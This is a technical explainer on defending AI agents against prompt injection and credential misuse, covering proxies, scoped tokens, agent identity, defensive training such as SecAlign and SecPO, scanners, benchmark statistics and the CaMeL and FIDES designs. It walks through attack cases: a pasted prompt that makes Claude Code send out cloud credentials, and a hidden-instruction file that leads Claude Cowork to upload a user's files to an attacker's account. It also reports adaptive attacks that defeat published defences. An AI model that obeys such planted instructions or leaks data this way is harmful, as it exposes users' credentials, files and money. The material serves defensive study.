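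An attacker who controls an agent can misuse a key even if the agent never sees it. For example, the attacker might make the invoice assistant send a request through the proxy to pay the wrong account, without the assistant ever seeing the payment key. This is a smaller problem than a stolen key, because the attacker can do damage only through the agent and only while controlling it, but the user can still lose the full amount of the invoice.

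### Short-lived and narrow tokens

If a credential has to enter the sandbox, its value to a thief depends on what it permits. NIST's *Back to the Future* criticises the common practice of giving agents permanent keys. Such a key does not prove who is using it, often gives access to everything a service offers, and tends to end up in settings files and logs where others can find it.

NVIDIA recommends starting a sandbox with few or no credentials and adding only those the current task needs. Ideally, a separate program called a broker issues them on demand as tokens, which are digital passes with built-in limits. NIST and other bodies recommend several such limits, which a single token can combine.

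| Limit on the token | How it works | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Short life | The token contains an expiry time | Use of an old copy found in a log |
| Narrow scope | The token permits only certain operations | Making a payment with a token for reading invoices |
| Restricted audience | The token is valid for one named service | Use of a mail token at the bank |
| Proof of possession | The caller must also prove that it holds a matching secret key | Use of a copied token without that key |
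| Separate revocation | The operator can cancel this token alone | Having to lock out the user to stop the agent |

Proof of possession gives less protection if the token and its matching key are in the same sandbox, because malicious code there may be able to use both.

Claude Cowork combines several of these limits. The user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine, which receives a token with reduced rights for each session. Anthropic can revoke that token without affecting the user's credentials.

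Short-lived credentials help only if services keep checking them. The guidance led by the Australian Signals Directorate describes a customer-support agent whose permissions the company checks only at startup. Because the agent still relies on its old authorisations, an attacker who takes over a connected scheduling component can reach sensitive account functions and then the agents that handle billing and refunds. The guidance therefore recommends checking permissions again for every request and issuing credentials for high-impact actions only at the moment of use.

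A long task may outlast its token, however, so the software needs a way to renew the token, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which is a standards body for online identity. A token that renews itself indefinitely without a new check is not much better than a permanent key.

### The employee who pasted an attacker's request

Network and credential controls have to work even when the agent is following instructions its user typed. In Anthropic's exercise with the emailed prompt, Claude Code sent out the employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs.

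A model-level check had little evidence to use, because the upload was part of the user's own request and nothing in the text showed that someone else had written it. Anthropic says that a human contractor given those instructions would have done the same.

That comparison may be too generous. A cautious contractor might have asked why a setup script needed to send credentials to an unfamiliar address, and a model could learn to ask too. But developers sometimes have good reasons to move credentials, so a model would annoy them if it questioned every such request and would miss some harmful ones if it questioned fewer.

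A default-deny proxy would have stopped the theft even without a file boundary around the credentials, because it refuses connections to unknown addresses regardless of what the user intended. The 25 runs all used the same prompt and measured how reliably the agent carried it out, not how often employees fall for such emails.

After the exercise, staff shared the working prompt on Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's internal agents read Slack. The company added a distinctive marker to the thread so that it would notice if an agent picked up the text.

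### The leak through an approved address

A default-deny proxy would not have helped in Anthropic's other case, because the data went to an approved address. The security firm PromptArmor found the weakness in Claude Cowork, and Willison (2026) described it on 14 January in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*.

Cowork's allowlist included Anthropic's API, the interface through which programs use the company's models, because the product cannot function without it. In PromptArmor's attack, a malicious file in the user's work folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder, and used the key to upload them to the API's file store. The proxy allowed the upload because its destination was on the allowlist, and the files arrived in the attacker's Anthropic account.

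Anthropic now suggests thinking of each allowlist entry as a "capability grant", whereas it had thought of its allowlist as a filter on destinations. The server at an approved address can do many things for many customers. Cowork needed Anthropic's API to answer prompts, but the API also stores files for anyone with an account, and approving its address allowed both functions with any customer's key. The same problem can arise with any approved site where strangers can open accounts and receive data, such as a code-hosting service that the agent needs only for downloads.

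Removing the API from the list would have broken the product, so Anthropic added a proxy that intercepts all traffic to the API and passes a request only if it carries the token issued to that virtual machine for the session. The proxy rejects a request that uses an attacker's key, even if it is sent to the correct address. It also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. Since the session token belongs to the user, the agent can no longer use the API to put files in someone else's account.

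The new proxy runs inside the virtual machine, although Anthropic generally advises keeping proxies outside the agent's boundary. Anthropic explains that its servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other programs, and that a request's origin can be identified only inside the virtual machine. However, malicious code that gained full control of the virtual machine might be able to tamper with the proxy, which would be harder to reach if it ran outside.

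A better model-level defence might have detected this upload, because the user had not asked Claude to upload the folder with an unfamiliar key. Anthropic's claim that the model layer had nothing unusual to catch is therefore less convincing here than it was for the pasted prompt. The session-token check is still preferable because it does not depend on the model detecting anything.

### Why the custom proxy failed

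Anthropic had built the proxy that let the files out itself, while the established isolation software around it did not fail. The company therefore advises developers to be wary of components they build themselves, and its deployment guide lists existing proxies, such as Envoy and Squid, that they can use instead.

This advice is sensible, but an established proxy would probably not have prevented the Cowork leak. Anthropic's proxy enforced its list correctly, and Squid would have allowed the same upload if given the same list and no further rule. The mistake was in the rule, and each company has to write its own rules because only it knows which accounts and functions its agent needs. Anthropic's fix was itself custom software. Mature components reduce programming errors, and the time they save is best spent testing the rules.

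The evidence is also limited to a handful of incidents at one company, but researchers have since found a flaw in another vendor's filter. In *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, Smalley (2026) reported in October that the flaw, in the network filtering of Vercel's sandbox, could let agents send data beyond approved destinations.

### Whose identity the agent uses

When a proxy adds a credential to an agent's request, the credential can belong to the user, in which case the agent inherits that person's permissions, or to a separate identity for the agent. Anthropic calls the choice an open question and expects the answer to be a mix of the two.

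The easy option is to let an agent inherit the user's identity, either by giving it the user's password or by running it in the user's own account on their computer. The agent can then do whatever the user can, and other systems cannot distinguish between them. *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (Darinor, 2026) gives the example of a web page that tricks an agent into exporting a customer list at two in the morning, which the company's security records show as a legitimate export by an employee.

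An agent with its own identity appears in the records under its own name, and its operator can shut it off without locking anyone out. The Australian guidance favours this approach, and adds that each agent should have its own cryptographic keys and that operators should keep a register of agents and refuse any that are not on it. But an agent with its own permissions may reveal information that the person asking is not allowed to see. For example, if a calendar agent can read everyone's meetings, an employee may be able to learn from it about meetings that the calendar itself would hide from them. This is the confused deputy problem again, and it does not arise in the same way when the agent has only the permissions of the person asking.

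Delegation tries to avoid both problems. The agent keeps its own identity but carries proof that a particular person has authorised it to act for them, within stated limits. OAuth, the standard that many websites use to grant apps limited access, has supported this since January 2020 through an extension called token exchange. One token identifies both the person and the agent, so a bank could let a bookkeeper pay any invoice but cap what the bookkeeper's agent may pay. Darinor writes that most agent software still uses impersonation.

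Delegation makes it easier to establish what happened, but does not by itself prevent an attack. If a planted instruction leads the assistant to make a payment within its limits to a false account, both names on the token are still genuine. Anthropic similarly says that in a data theft the log may show only a successful, authorised request.

OAuth also handles several common arrangements poorly. South notes that its designers had individual users in mind, so no popular protocol covers an agent in a group chat whose members have different permissions. An agent may hand part of its task to another agent, which should receive less authority than the first, but there is no settled way to ensure this along a whole chain. Some agents alternate between working for a user and working independently. Agents that click through websites in a browser bypass the token system, because the site detects only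 the user's logged-in session.

Consumers are harder to protect than employees, because a shop or bank has little control over the agents its customers choose. NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords with agents until the secure method is also the easy one. Better identification could also reduce privacy. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) asks how identifying agents would affect the people they represent. A permanent identifier that makes an agent accountable could also let websites track its user across services.

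No official standard settles these questions yet. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how to tie an agent's actions to a human's authorisation, and how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reported over 600 formal responses. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence"), has a summary of the comments but no finished guide. The initial project covers agents that a company runs itself, but not those that arrive from untrusted outsiders.

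## Making the model resist injected instructions

Besides limiting what an agent can access, developers can make its model less likely to follow instructions injected through outside content, such as a PDF. They can mark the text the model receives, train the model to resist these instructions, or scan incoming content before it reaches the model.

### Marking text by its source

The earliest defences were extra instructions in the system prompt. These sometimes prevented leaks, but attackers soon learned to cancel them with instructions of their own.

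Spotlighting, from 2024, is more systematic. In its usual form, the harness marks untrusted text, for example with special delimiters around an email, and the system prompt tells the model not to follow instructions in marked text. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant that marks the trusted text instead and tells the model to pay extra attention to it. A related method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model focused on the request.

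These methods add little overhead and need no retraining. In early tests on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office tasks with planted instructions, the benchmark's own attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time. But the marks are only extra tokens, and a model that hasn't been trained to use them may ignore them.

### Training the model to separate instructions from data

StruQ, also from 2024, trains the model to respect the separation. The harness sends the trusted prompt and the untrusted data as separate messages with different roles, and a software library joins them into the single string that the model reads. A well-written library prevents anything in the data from closing its own message and opening a genuine user message. An attacker can still imitate the boundary between messages, so StruQ fine-tunes the model on examples with simulated injections in the data, where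 the correct answer ignores them.

StruQ resembles the parameterised queries that solved SQL injection. However, parameterised queries prevent a database engine from running data as a command, whereas StruQ only trains the model not to follow instructions in the data.

SecAlign and its successor, Meta-SecAlign (2025), show the model a bad answer as well as a good one. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, explain how Meta-SecAlign builds its training examples from an ordinary collection of instructions, with no human labelling:

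1. Take a request and the data that goes with it, such as a question about a document.
2. Insert an unrelated instruction at the beginning or end of the data. Call the result *x*.
3. Run the original, undefended model on the request without the insertion. Its reply is the good answer, *y*⁺.
4. Run the same model on the inserted instruction alone. Its reply is the bad answer, *y*⁻.

Training then minimises a loss known as direct preference optimisation, or DPO:

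*L* = −log σ( β log [π(*y*⁺ | *x*) / π₀(*y*⁺ | *x*)] − β log [π(*y*⁻ | *x*) / π₀(*y*⁻ | *x*)] )

Here π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model in training gives answer *y* to input *x*, and π₀ is the same probability under the fixed original model. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant that sets how strongly the comparison counts. The loss shrinks as the good answer becomes more likely, and the bad answer less likely, relative to the original model.

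At the start, the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log ½, or about 0.69. With β = 0.1, if training makes the good answer ten times as likely and the bad answer a tenth as likely, the loss falls to about 0.49.

Meta-SecAlign reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo's fixed attacks.

### Ranking instructions by source

StruQ and SecAlign distinguish only between a prompt the model should obey and data it should not. OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, also from 2024, ranks all the roles by priority. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) explains that training teaches the model to follow the higher-ranked instruction when two conflict.

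The ranking covers direct injection as well as indirect. If a developer instructs a shop's chatbot not to give refunds above a certain sum, a customer's message should not override that instruction. An instruction inside a PDF ranks lower still, because it arrives as a tool result.

A ranking of instructions resolves conflicts between them, so it helps less when they don't conflict. In Anthropic's exercise with the emailed prompt, the harmful instruction came from the user, and apparently no higher-ranked instruction forbade it. The ranking also depends on the model recognising which level a passage belongs to, and Ye and colleagues found that models judge this largely by style.

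### Scanning tool results before the model reads them

A scanner is a separate classifier that examines incoming text for signs of an injection. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that checks files, web pages, command output and replies from external tools before they enter the agent's context. When the scanner finds something suspicious, it leaves the text in place and adds a warning to the agent to distrust the content and return to the user's request.

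When the scanner wrongly flags text, adding a warning does less harm than deleting the text. If it flags a genuine invoice because the supplier wrote "please update our bank details", an assistant that receives the invoice with a warning can still read the amount. However, malicious text also still reaches the model, which may obey it despite the warning.

The scanner can be a small, fast model, since it doesn't have to do the agent's reasoning. Anthropic accepts the added delay because the attack would be hard to detect afterwards. Anthropic also uses a second classifier that reviews the agent's actions and never receives the tool results, so a planted instruction would have to get past both. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* lists content classifiers as one of several layers around Gemini, which also include removing suspicious links and asking the user for confirmation.

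### Why fixed test sets flatter defences

In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues, a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

The researchers tested each defence with the kind of attack they thought most likely to work, adjusted to the defence's design. Some attacks used a language model to revise the wording repeatedly in response to scores, and others trained an attacking model by trial and error. The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 human participants.

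| Defence against injection | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Above 95% |
| StruQ | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 96% |
| Scanners: Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| Scanner: PIGuard | 71% |
| MELON, which reruns the agent without the user's request and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

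The rates are not comparable across defences, because Nasr and colleagues mostly kept each defence's original test. They also gave attackers ample computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, regardless of how much computing power that took. Even so, Meta-SecAlign's fall from 98% protection to 4% is too large for these choices to explain.

Part of the problem is that developers often overfit a defence to known attacks and then test it on similar ones. In most areas of machine learning, a system that handles only familiar cases is still useful, but an attacker can look for unfamiliar ones. A fixed test set also contains attacks written before the defence existed, so none targets its particular weaknesses. The attacks that succeeded against StruQ, for example, mostly imitated system-level messages.

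Many of the successful injections also looked like routine office rules, so a scanner strict enough to catch them would block many harmless messages. Nasr and colleagues still consider scanners worth having, because they stop unsophisticated attacks with little overhead.

*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which presents a platform for comparing defences, also notes that many defences first reported as effective later proved weak when tested on more varied attacks and tasks.

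### Training against stronger attacks

Nasr and colleagues saw some hope in training. In computer vision, real robustness came from adversarial training, in which an attacker searches for new weaknesses in the model as it learns. Google DeepMind (2025) had already hardened Gemini in May 2025 with attacks that adapt over time, but warned that "no model is completely immune".

SecPO, from October 2026, applies the idea to SecAlign. Some of its researchers also built StruQ and SecAlign, and they identify two mistakes in that earlier work. One was training on weak, fixed injections. For each training example, SecPO instead has an attacking model propose eight injections, keeps the one that works best on the current version of the model being trained, and repeats this for 30 rounds.

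The other mistake was in the DPO loss. Under certain conditions, minimising it is equivalent to rewarding safe answers while penalising the model for moving away from the original model, π₀, on the same injected input. That penalty makes sense in DPO's usual applications, where the original model is a good reference, but here the original model obeys injections, so the penalty pulls the new model back towards the behaviour that training should remove.

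SecPO replaces π₀(*y* | *x*) in the formula with π₀(*y* | *x*₀), where *x*₀ is the same input without the injection. An ideal model would answer as if the injection were absent, and the original model's behaviour on clean input shows what that answer would look like. The new model can therefore stay close to this reference without becoming less secure.

Chen and colleagues compared three versions of Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model:

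| Test | No defence | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, AgentDojo, fixed attacks | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| Attack success, AgentDojo, up to 800 adaptive attempts | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| Attack success, DTaP-Bench, strong fixed attacks | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |
| Utility, AgentDojo without attacks | 89.7% | 87.6% | 90.7% |

Meta-SecAlign performed almost perfectly against the fixed AgentDojo attacks but barely better than no defence against adaptive attacks. SecPO's improvement is large, with no measurable loss of utility on AgentDojo. However, the adaptive test covered only 80 scenarios, so 8.8% is seven scenarios. The AgentDojo runs also repeated the user's request after the untrusted text, as in prompt sandwiching, and the model ran with its step-by-step reasoning switched off.

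Adversarial training takes a lot of compute, but the injections it finds can be reused to train another model. Chen and colleagues ran the full search on a much smaller model, saved the injections, and trained the 27-billion-parameter model on them in seven hours. So despite the warning against fixed training sets, such a set can work if it comes from a strong search.

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI took the approach much further by training an attacking model, GPT-Red, against a varied group of defending models that were learning at the same time. GPT-Red earns a reward when its injection works, provided that a realistic attacker could have placed the text there. A defender earns a reward for resisting the injection and for completing the user's task, so it gains little by refusing everything. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks, which then become training material.

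According to Wallace and colleagues, this was the largest documented training run for the safety of a language model. GPT-Red found more working attacks than human testers and successfully attacked all of OpenAI's earlier GPT-5 models. One of the attacks it discovered uses text that imitates the target model's reasoning, which exploits the same weakness that Ye and colleagues measured. OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, which it calls its most robust model so far, but it says robustness "remains far from solved".

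### When more training attacks made agents weaker

A larger collection of attacks is not always better. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, November 2026) reports an experiment by researchers from three universities: Waterloo in Canada, Zhejiang in China and KTH in Sweden. They ran two automated attack tools against the same small model, retrained a separate copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks, and tested both copies with three kinds of attack that neither had seen.

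| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks broken, out of 560 | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Successful attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Worst result after retraining, out of 40 tasks | 19 hijacked (47.5%) | 11 hijacked (27.5%) |

Although PISmith was the better attacker, training on its collection of attacks produced the weaker defence. The researchers attribute this at least partly to repetition, since a tool that finds a working trick tends to reuse it across tasks. Both tools reward variety, but they measure it by differences in wording, and RL-Hammer's developers had noticed their tool satisfying this measure by changing capitalisation or adding irrelevant text. An agent trained on thousands of versions of a few tricks may learn to resist little beyond those tricks.

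The evidence is limited. A difference of eight tasks out of 40 could be chance, and the researchers chose those 40 because simple attacks had already succeeded on them. But the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups they tried, which makes it more credible. It also fits Wallace and colleagues' observation that models quickly overfit to the attack patterns in small datasets.

PIPETTE trains agents to resist injected instructions. It sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attacking tool an extra reward for using a new one. It also trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request, because agents hardened by standard methods can learn to abandon the task whenever they meet suspicious text. On AgentDojo, standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against agents trained this way. Adaptive attackers with about 250 tries succeeded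 on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. Without attacks, one hardened model completed 65% of its tasks, up from 62% before training.

*AutoPI* (2026), another attack tool from the same month, also makes variety of techniques a goal in itself. It notes that most earlier tools aimed only for a high success rate with few queries.

### What a success rate of 0.1% means

Companies often publish a single attack success rate for a model, which can be hard to interpret. On a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, Anthropic reports a rate of 5–6% for Claude Opus 4.7 after 100 adaptive attempts. If the 100 attempts were independent and each had a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 9.5%.

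The lower observed figure suggests that the attempts are not independent, but rounding could also explain it. A true single-attempt rate of 0.05%, which rounds to 0.1%, would give 4.9% after 100 independent attempts. Anthropic's June 2026 system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos 5 lists three models with the same rounded rate of 0.1%, but their rates after 100 attempts were 4.8%, 6.1% and 9.6%.

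The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported figures for an older model, which are clearer because the rates are higher. Attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% after ten and more than 99% after 100.

The main reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Repeated failure suggests that a scenario is hard, so the next attempt is less likely to succeed than the average suggests. Suppose that attacks succeed 2% of the time in one scenario out of 20 and never in the other 19. The average success rate for a single attempt is 0.1%, but the average chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is only 4.3%, because 19 of the scenarios remain safe. Similar attacks also tend to fail together. An adaptive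 attacker has the opposite effect, because they can learn from each failure to improve the next attempt.

Anthropic's coding tests show the same clustering. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios against Claude Opus 4.8, with reasoning switched on and no extra safeguards, and 7% of all attempts succeeded. The successes came from 23 scenarios, while the other 17 withstood all 200 attempts. If the successes had been spread evenly, practically every scenario would have been breached at least once. The average can therefore mislead a particular company, because its agent may resemble a scenario that never failed or one that failed often.

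The benchmark is also less adaptive than it sounds, because the attacks are not tailored to the model under test. Gray Swan takes them from an existing pool, built by thousands of expert testers, and chooses ones that have worked against several models. Anthropic says that its models have scored close to the best possible result for several releases, and that it has not found a good replacement benchmark for comparing companies.

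In a different test, however, professional testers' injections succeeded in 29.7% of attempts when Mythos 5 operated a web browser without extra safeguards. Anthropic's existing safeguards reduced this to 6.5%, and an updated set reduced it to zero across 129 scenarios. Anthropic developed the update in response to the earlier results, so the zero is weaker evidence than it would be on new scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, also had no failures in 129 browser scenarios. In a general Gray Swan test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

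### The Trajectory Labs test

All 720 attempts against Anthropic's newest models failed in a commissioned test that Trajectory Labs ran in July 2026. The test used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, with ten tries each. A successful attempt would have meant serious harm, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data. The full results are in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

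Each model ran with and without automatic review, in which software checks the agent's actions in place of a person.

| Model | Without automatic review | With automatic review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

For the Claude models, almost all the protection came from the models themselves. A rate of 0.09% is about two successes in 2,160 attempts, so the test can hardly show whether automatic review added anything. For GPT-5.6 Sol, review stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

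The comparison between companies is less reliable, because Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not in the test. This might have put the newer Claude models at a disadvantage, since related models can share weaknesses, or helped them, if Anthropic had already corrected those weaknesses. Nobody adapted the attacks to the models tested, so the results show how well attacks built for another model transfer, but not how the tested models would fare against an attacker who studied them.

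Both companies' agents used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built, which lacked the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. OpenAI's model did worse on browser tasks, so this setup may have affected its score. OpenAI also released a new version of its automatic review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

Even if the 72 scenarios were a random sample of real situations, finding no failures among them would be compatible with up to about 4% of situations being vulnerable.

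### Stronger attackers in November 2026

By autumn 2026, human testers were also finding fewer successful attacks. Fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from Gray Swan's public contest worked against recent Gemini models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) concluded that prompt injection was still not solved.

Their attacker is a group of 16 AI agents that share notes and build on each other's best attempts, with at most 320 tries per scenario. In each of the 100 scenarios, the attacker tries to get the target to make a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's request, such as recording a blood pressure reading while booking a tutor. Because the call is harmless, the target cannot rely on recognising danger and has to notice that the instruction came from a source it should not obey.

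Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model tested, resisted in 87% of scenarios when the attacker had 150 tries and in 66% with the full budget. The open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash each resisted in only 1% with the full budget.

Stronger attackers succeeded much more often. When weaker Gemini models controlled the attacking agents, they broke Gemini 4 Argon's resistance in almost no scenarios within 150 tries. The attacks succeeded in 13% of scenarios when another copy of Gemini 4 Argon was in control. A company that tests its model only against a weaker attacker could therefore report near-perfect resistance, and that result could become outdated as soon as attackers gain access to a better model.

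These rates probably overstate the danger to a typical Gemini user. Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's defences outside the model, and a model may resist a harmful request more firmly than a harmless one. Anthropic points out about its own tests that real attackers rarely get hundreds of tries at the same target without someone noticing. But Kurakin and colleagues argue that a series of individually harmless actions can add up to a serious attack.

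The strongest attacker was especially good at making the unwanted tool call look necessary for the user's own task. Chen and colleagues encountered a similar difficulty with their method, SecPO. Injections closely related to the user's request succeeded 12.3% of the time, compared with 7.6% for injections overall. SecPO also assumes that the harness can label untrusted text for the model and that the model should never follow instructions in that text. Real tasks often require the model to follow such instructions, for example when a user asks an agent to follow the steps in a document, so Wang and colleagues built their AgentPI benchmark around these tasks.

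The invoice assistant could ignore every planted instruction and still send money to an attacker. The user asked it to read the account number from a PDF and pay that account, and a PDF with a false number need not contain any instruction. To prevent this, the software around the model has to track where the account number came from and restrict what the assistant may do with it, as designs such as CaMeL attempt to do.

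## Keeping untrusted data from steering the agent's actions

Training and scanning make a model less likely to obey a planted instruction. Other defences assume that it will sometimes obey, and limit the consequences. Most of these defences fix the set of permitted actions before the agent reads any untrusted data.

### Planning before reading

The simplest version is plan-then-execute. A model writes a plan after seeing only the user's request and the list of tools. The agent then opens emails and web pages, but it may take only the steps in the plan. If the user asks it to pay an emailed invoice, the plan would be to find the email, read the attachment and make one payment. If the attachment also contains an instruction to forward some contracts, the harness blocks that action because it isn't in the plan.

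*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a plan cannot use anything the agent learns along the way. This hardly matters for a routine payment, but a coding agent has to run a program, see how it fails and revise its guess, so nobody can write its whole plan in advance.

The plan also protects only the choice of steps, so a PDF can still supply a false account number.

### A privileged model and a quarantined model

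In 2023 Willison proposed a stricter separation, the Dual LLM pattern. A quarantined model with no tools processes untrusted text, and a privileged model calls tools without ever receiving that text. When the quarantined model summarises an email, ordinary code stores the summary in a variable and passes only the variable's name to the privileged model. The privileged model can call a tool to send "summary 1" to the user's manager, and the code inserts the actual text when the tool runs.

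An injection that completely takes over the quarantined model cannot make it call a tool, but can make it return false information. The quarantined model might report the attacker's account number as the supplier's, and the privileged model would pass the number on without seeing it. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes this as the gap in Willison's pattern, which protects the agent's plan but not the data that flows through it.

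### CaMeL

CaMeL tries to close that gap by recording the origin of every value. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced it in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It would handle the invoice roughly like this:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that finds the email, opens the attachment, extracts an amount and an account number, and calls the payment tool.
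2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores the email and the PDF as variables that the privileged model never sees.
3. The quarantined model reads the PDF and returns the amount and the account number.
4. The interpreter tags both values with their sources and with the people who may read them. Anything the program computes from them inherits these tags.
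5. Before the payment, the interpreter compares the tags with a security policy. If the policy says that account numbers must come from the company's own records, the payment stops here.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives the example of an injection that changes a recipient's address or a file name. The quarantined model may return the altered value, but the interpreter can still block the transfer based on the value's tags.

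*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines control-flow integrity as the guarantee that an agent's tool calls always follow a program that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data can still affect which of the program's existing branches runs. For example, if the program pays invoices that match a purchase order and alerts the user about the rest, a fake PDF invoice may trigger either branch, but it cannot add a third that forwards contracts.

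CaMeL's privileged model has to write the code that processes a tool's output before seeing any of that output, so someone must document the exact format of every tool's results. The model also cannot look at a result and revise its plan. Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026) say in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* that this restriction lowers the share of tasks CaMeL completes.

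CaMeL's implementation also has gaps. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite work by Garby and colleagues showing that the interpreter can miss indirect influence. Suppose a program starts with "urgent = no" and changes it to "yes" only if the PDF asks for quick payment. If the PDF doesn't ask, the program never changes the variable, so the variable keeps its trusted tag even though its value depends on the PDF. Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL can leak information when it retries a failed program, because the pattern of failures reveals something about the data.

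### Labels for integrity and secrecy

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s that attaches labels to data and carries them along wherever the data goes. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, worked out the rules for AI agents at Microsoft. They give each piece of data two labels:

- The integrity label is T (trusted) or U (untrusted). Data is untrusted if an attacker could have influenced it.
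- The secrecy label is the set of people who may read the data. A simpler version has only two values, public and secret.

When software combines two pieces of data, the result carries the restrictions of both. Combining their labels this way is called a join, written ⊔. For integrity, the result is trusted (T) only if both inputs are trusted, so T ⊔ T = T but T ⊔ U = U, where U means untrusted. For secrecy, only people who may read both inputs may read the result. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one file, and Ben, Carla and Dev another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

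Nobody can reliably trace which parts of a model's context influenced its answer. The software therefore assumes that all of them did. If the items in the context have labels ℓ₁ to ℓₙ, the model's output gets the label

ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ

Just before a tool runs, ordinary code checks the labels against the policy for that tool. Costa and colleagues give two basic rules:

1. A consequential tool call may go ahead only if the choice of tool and all of its arguments are trusted, which means that the join of their integrity labels is T.
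2. Data may go into a channel only if everyone who can read the channel may also read the data. If *R* is the set of people who can read the channel and *S* the set who may read the data, then *R* ⊆ *S*.

The secrecy rule limits what an action can reveal, but it does not stop an injection from triggering the action. The integrity rule does not stop a leak that the user deliberately requests. Applying both rules protects against planted instructions and oversharing. Neither check uses a language model, so the wording of an email cannot change the result.

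The secrecy guarantee covers only direct flows, so an observer might still learn something from which tools the agent calls. For example, if the agent sends a reminder only when an account is overdrawn, the recipient can infer the state of the account. Preventing this would require barring an agent that has read a secret from doing anything an outsider might notice, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

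### Hiding data so that the agent can keep working

Under these rules, an ordinary agent loop soon becomes useless, because once the agent reads one email from a stranger, its whole context is untrusted and the check blocks every consequential action.

FIDES, the agent that Costa and colleagues built, hides data selectively. When a tool returns something that would make the context's label more restrictive, FIDES stores that part in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model still sees the rest, such as an email's date if the mail system generated it. The context stays trusted, so the agent can continue in the normal loop and doesn't need a complete program at the start.

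The model can use hidden data in two ways. It can query a quarantined model about a variable, and the answer goes into another variable. It can also read a variable directly, but then the context takes on that variable's label.

FIDES can limit the information the agent gets from opening a variable by restricting the quarantined model's answer to a fixed form. For example, if the user asks the agent to create a calendar event if an email proposes a meeting, the quarantined model answers only yes or no, and the agent opens that answer. An attacker could make the answer wrong, but could hardly fit an instruction into a single bit. If the answer is yes, the agent has the quarantined model extract the date and participants into another variable, and passes them to the calendar without reading them. FIDES also records the form of each answer in its label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes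 or no where it would refuse untrusted free text.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) treats CaMeL and FIDES as implementations of Willison's pattern. Microsoft (2026) added FIDES to its Agent Framework developer toolkit as an experimental feature in May 2026.

### The invoice under the labels

Suppose the company's finance team runs the invoice assistant and labels its data like this:

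| Data | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | T | Anyone |
| Supplier records in the accounts system | T | Finance team |
| Purchase orders and contracts in the folder | T | Finance team |
| Text of the email and the PDF | U | Finance team and the supplier |

If the PDF contains a planted instruction to forward the contracts to an outside address, an agent with hidden variables never reads the instruction. Even if it did, the check would block the email, both because the email tool counts as consequential and the context would be untrusted, and because the outside address is not among the contracts' permitted readers.

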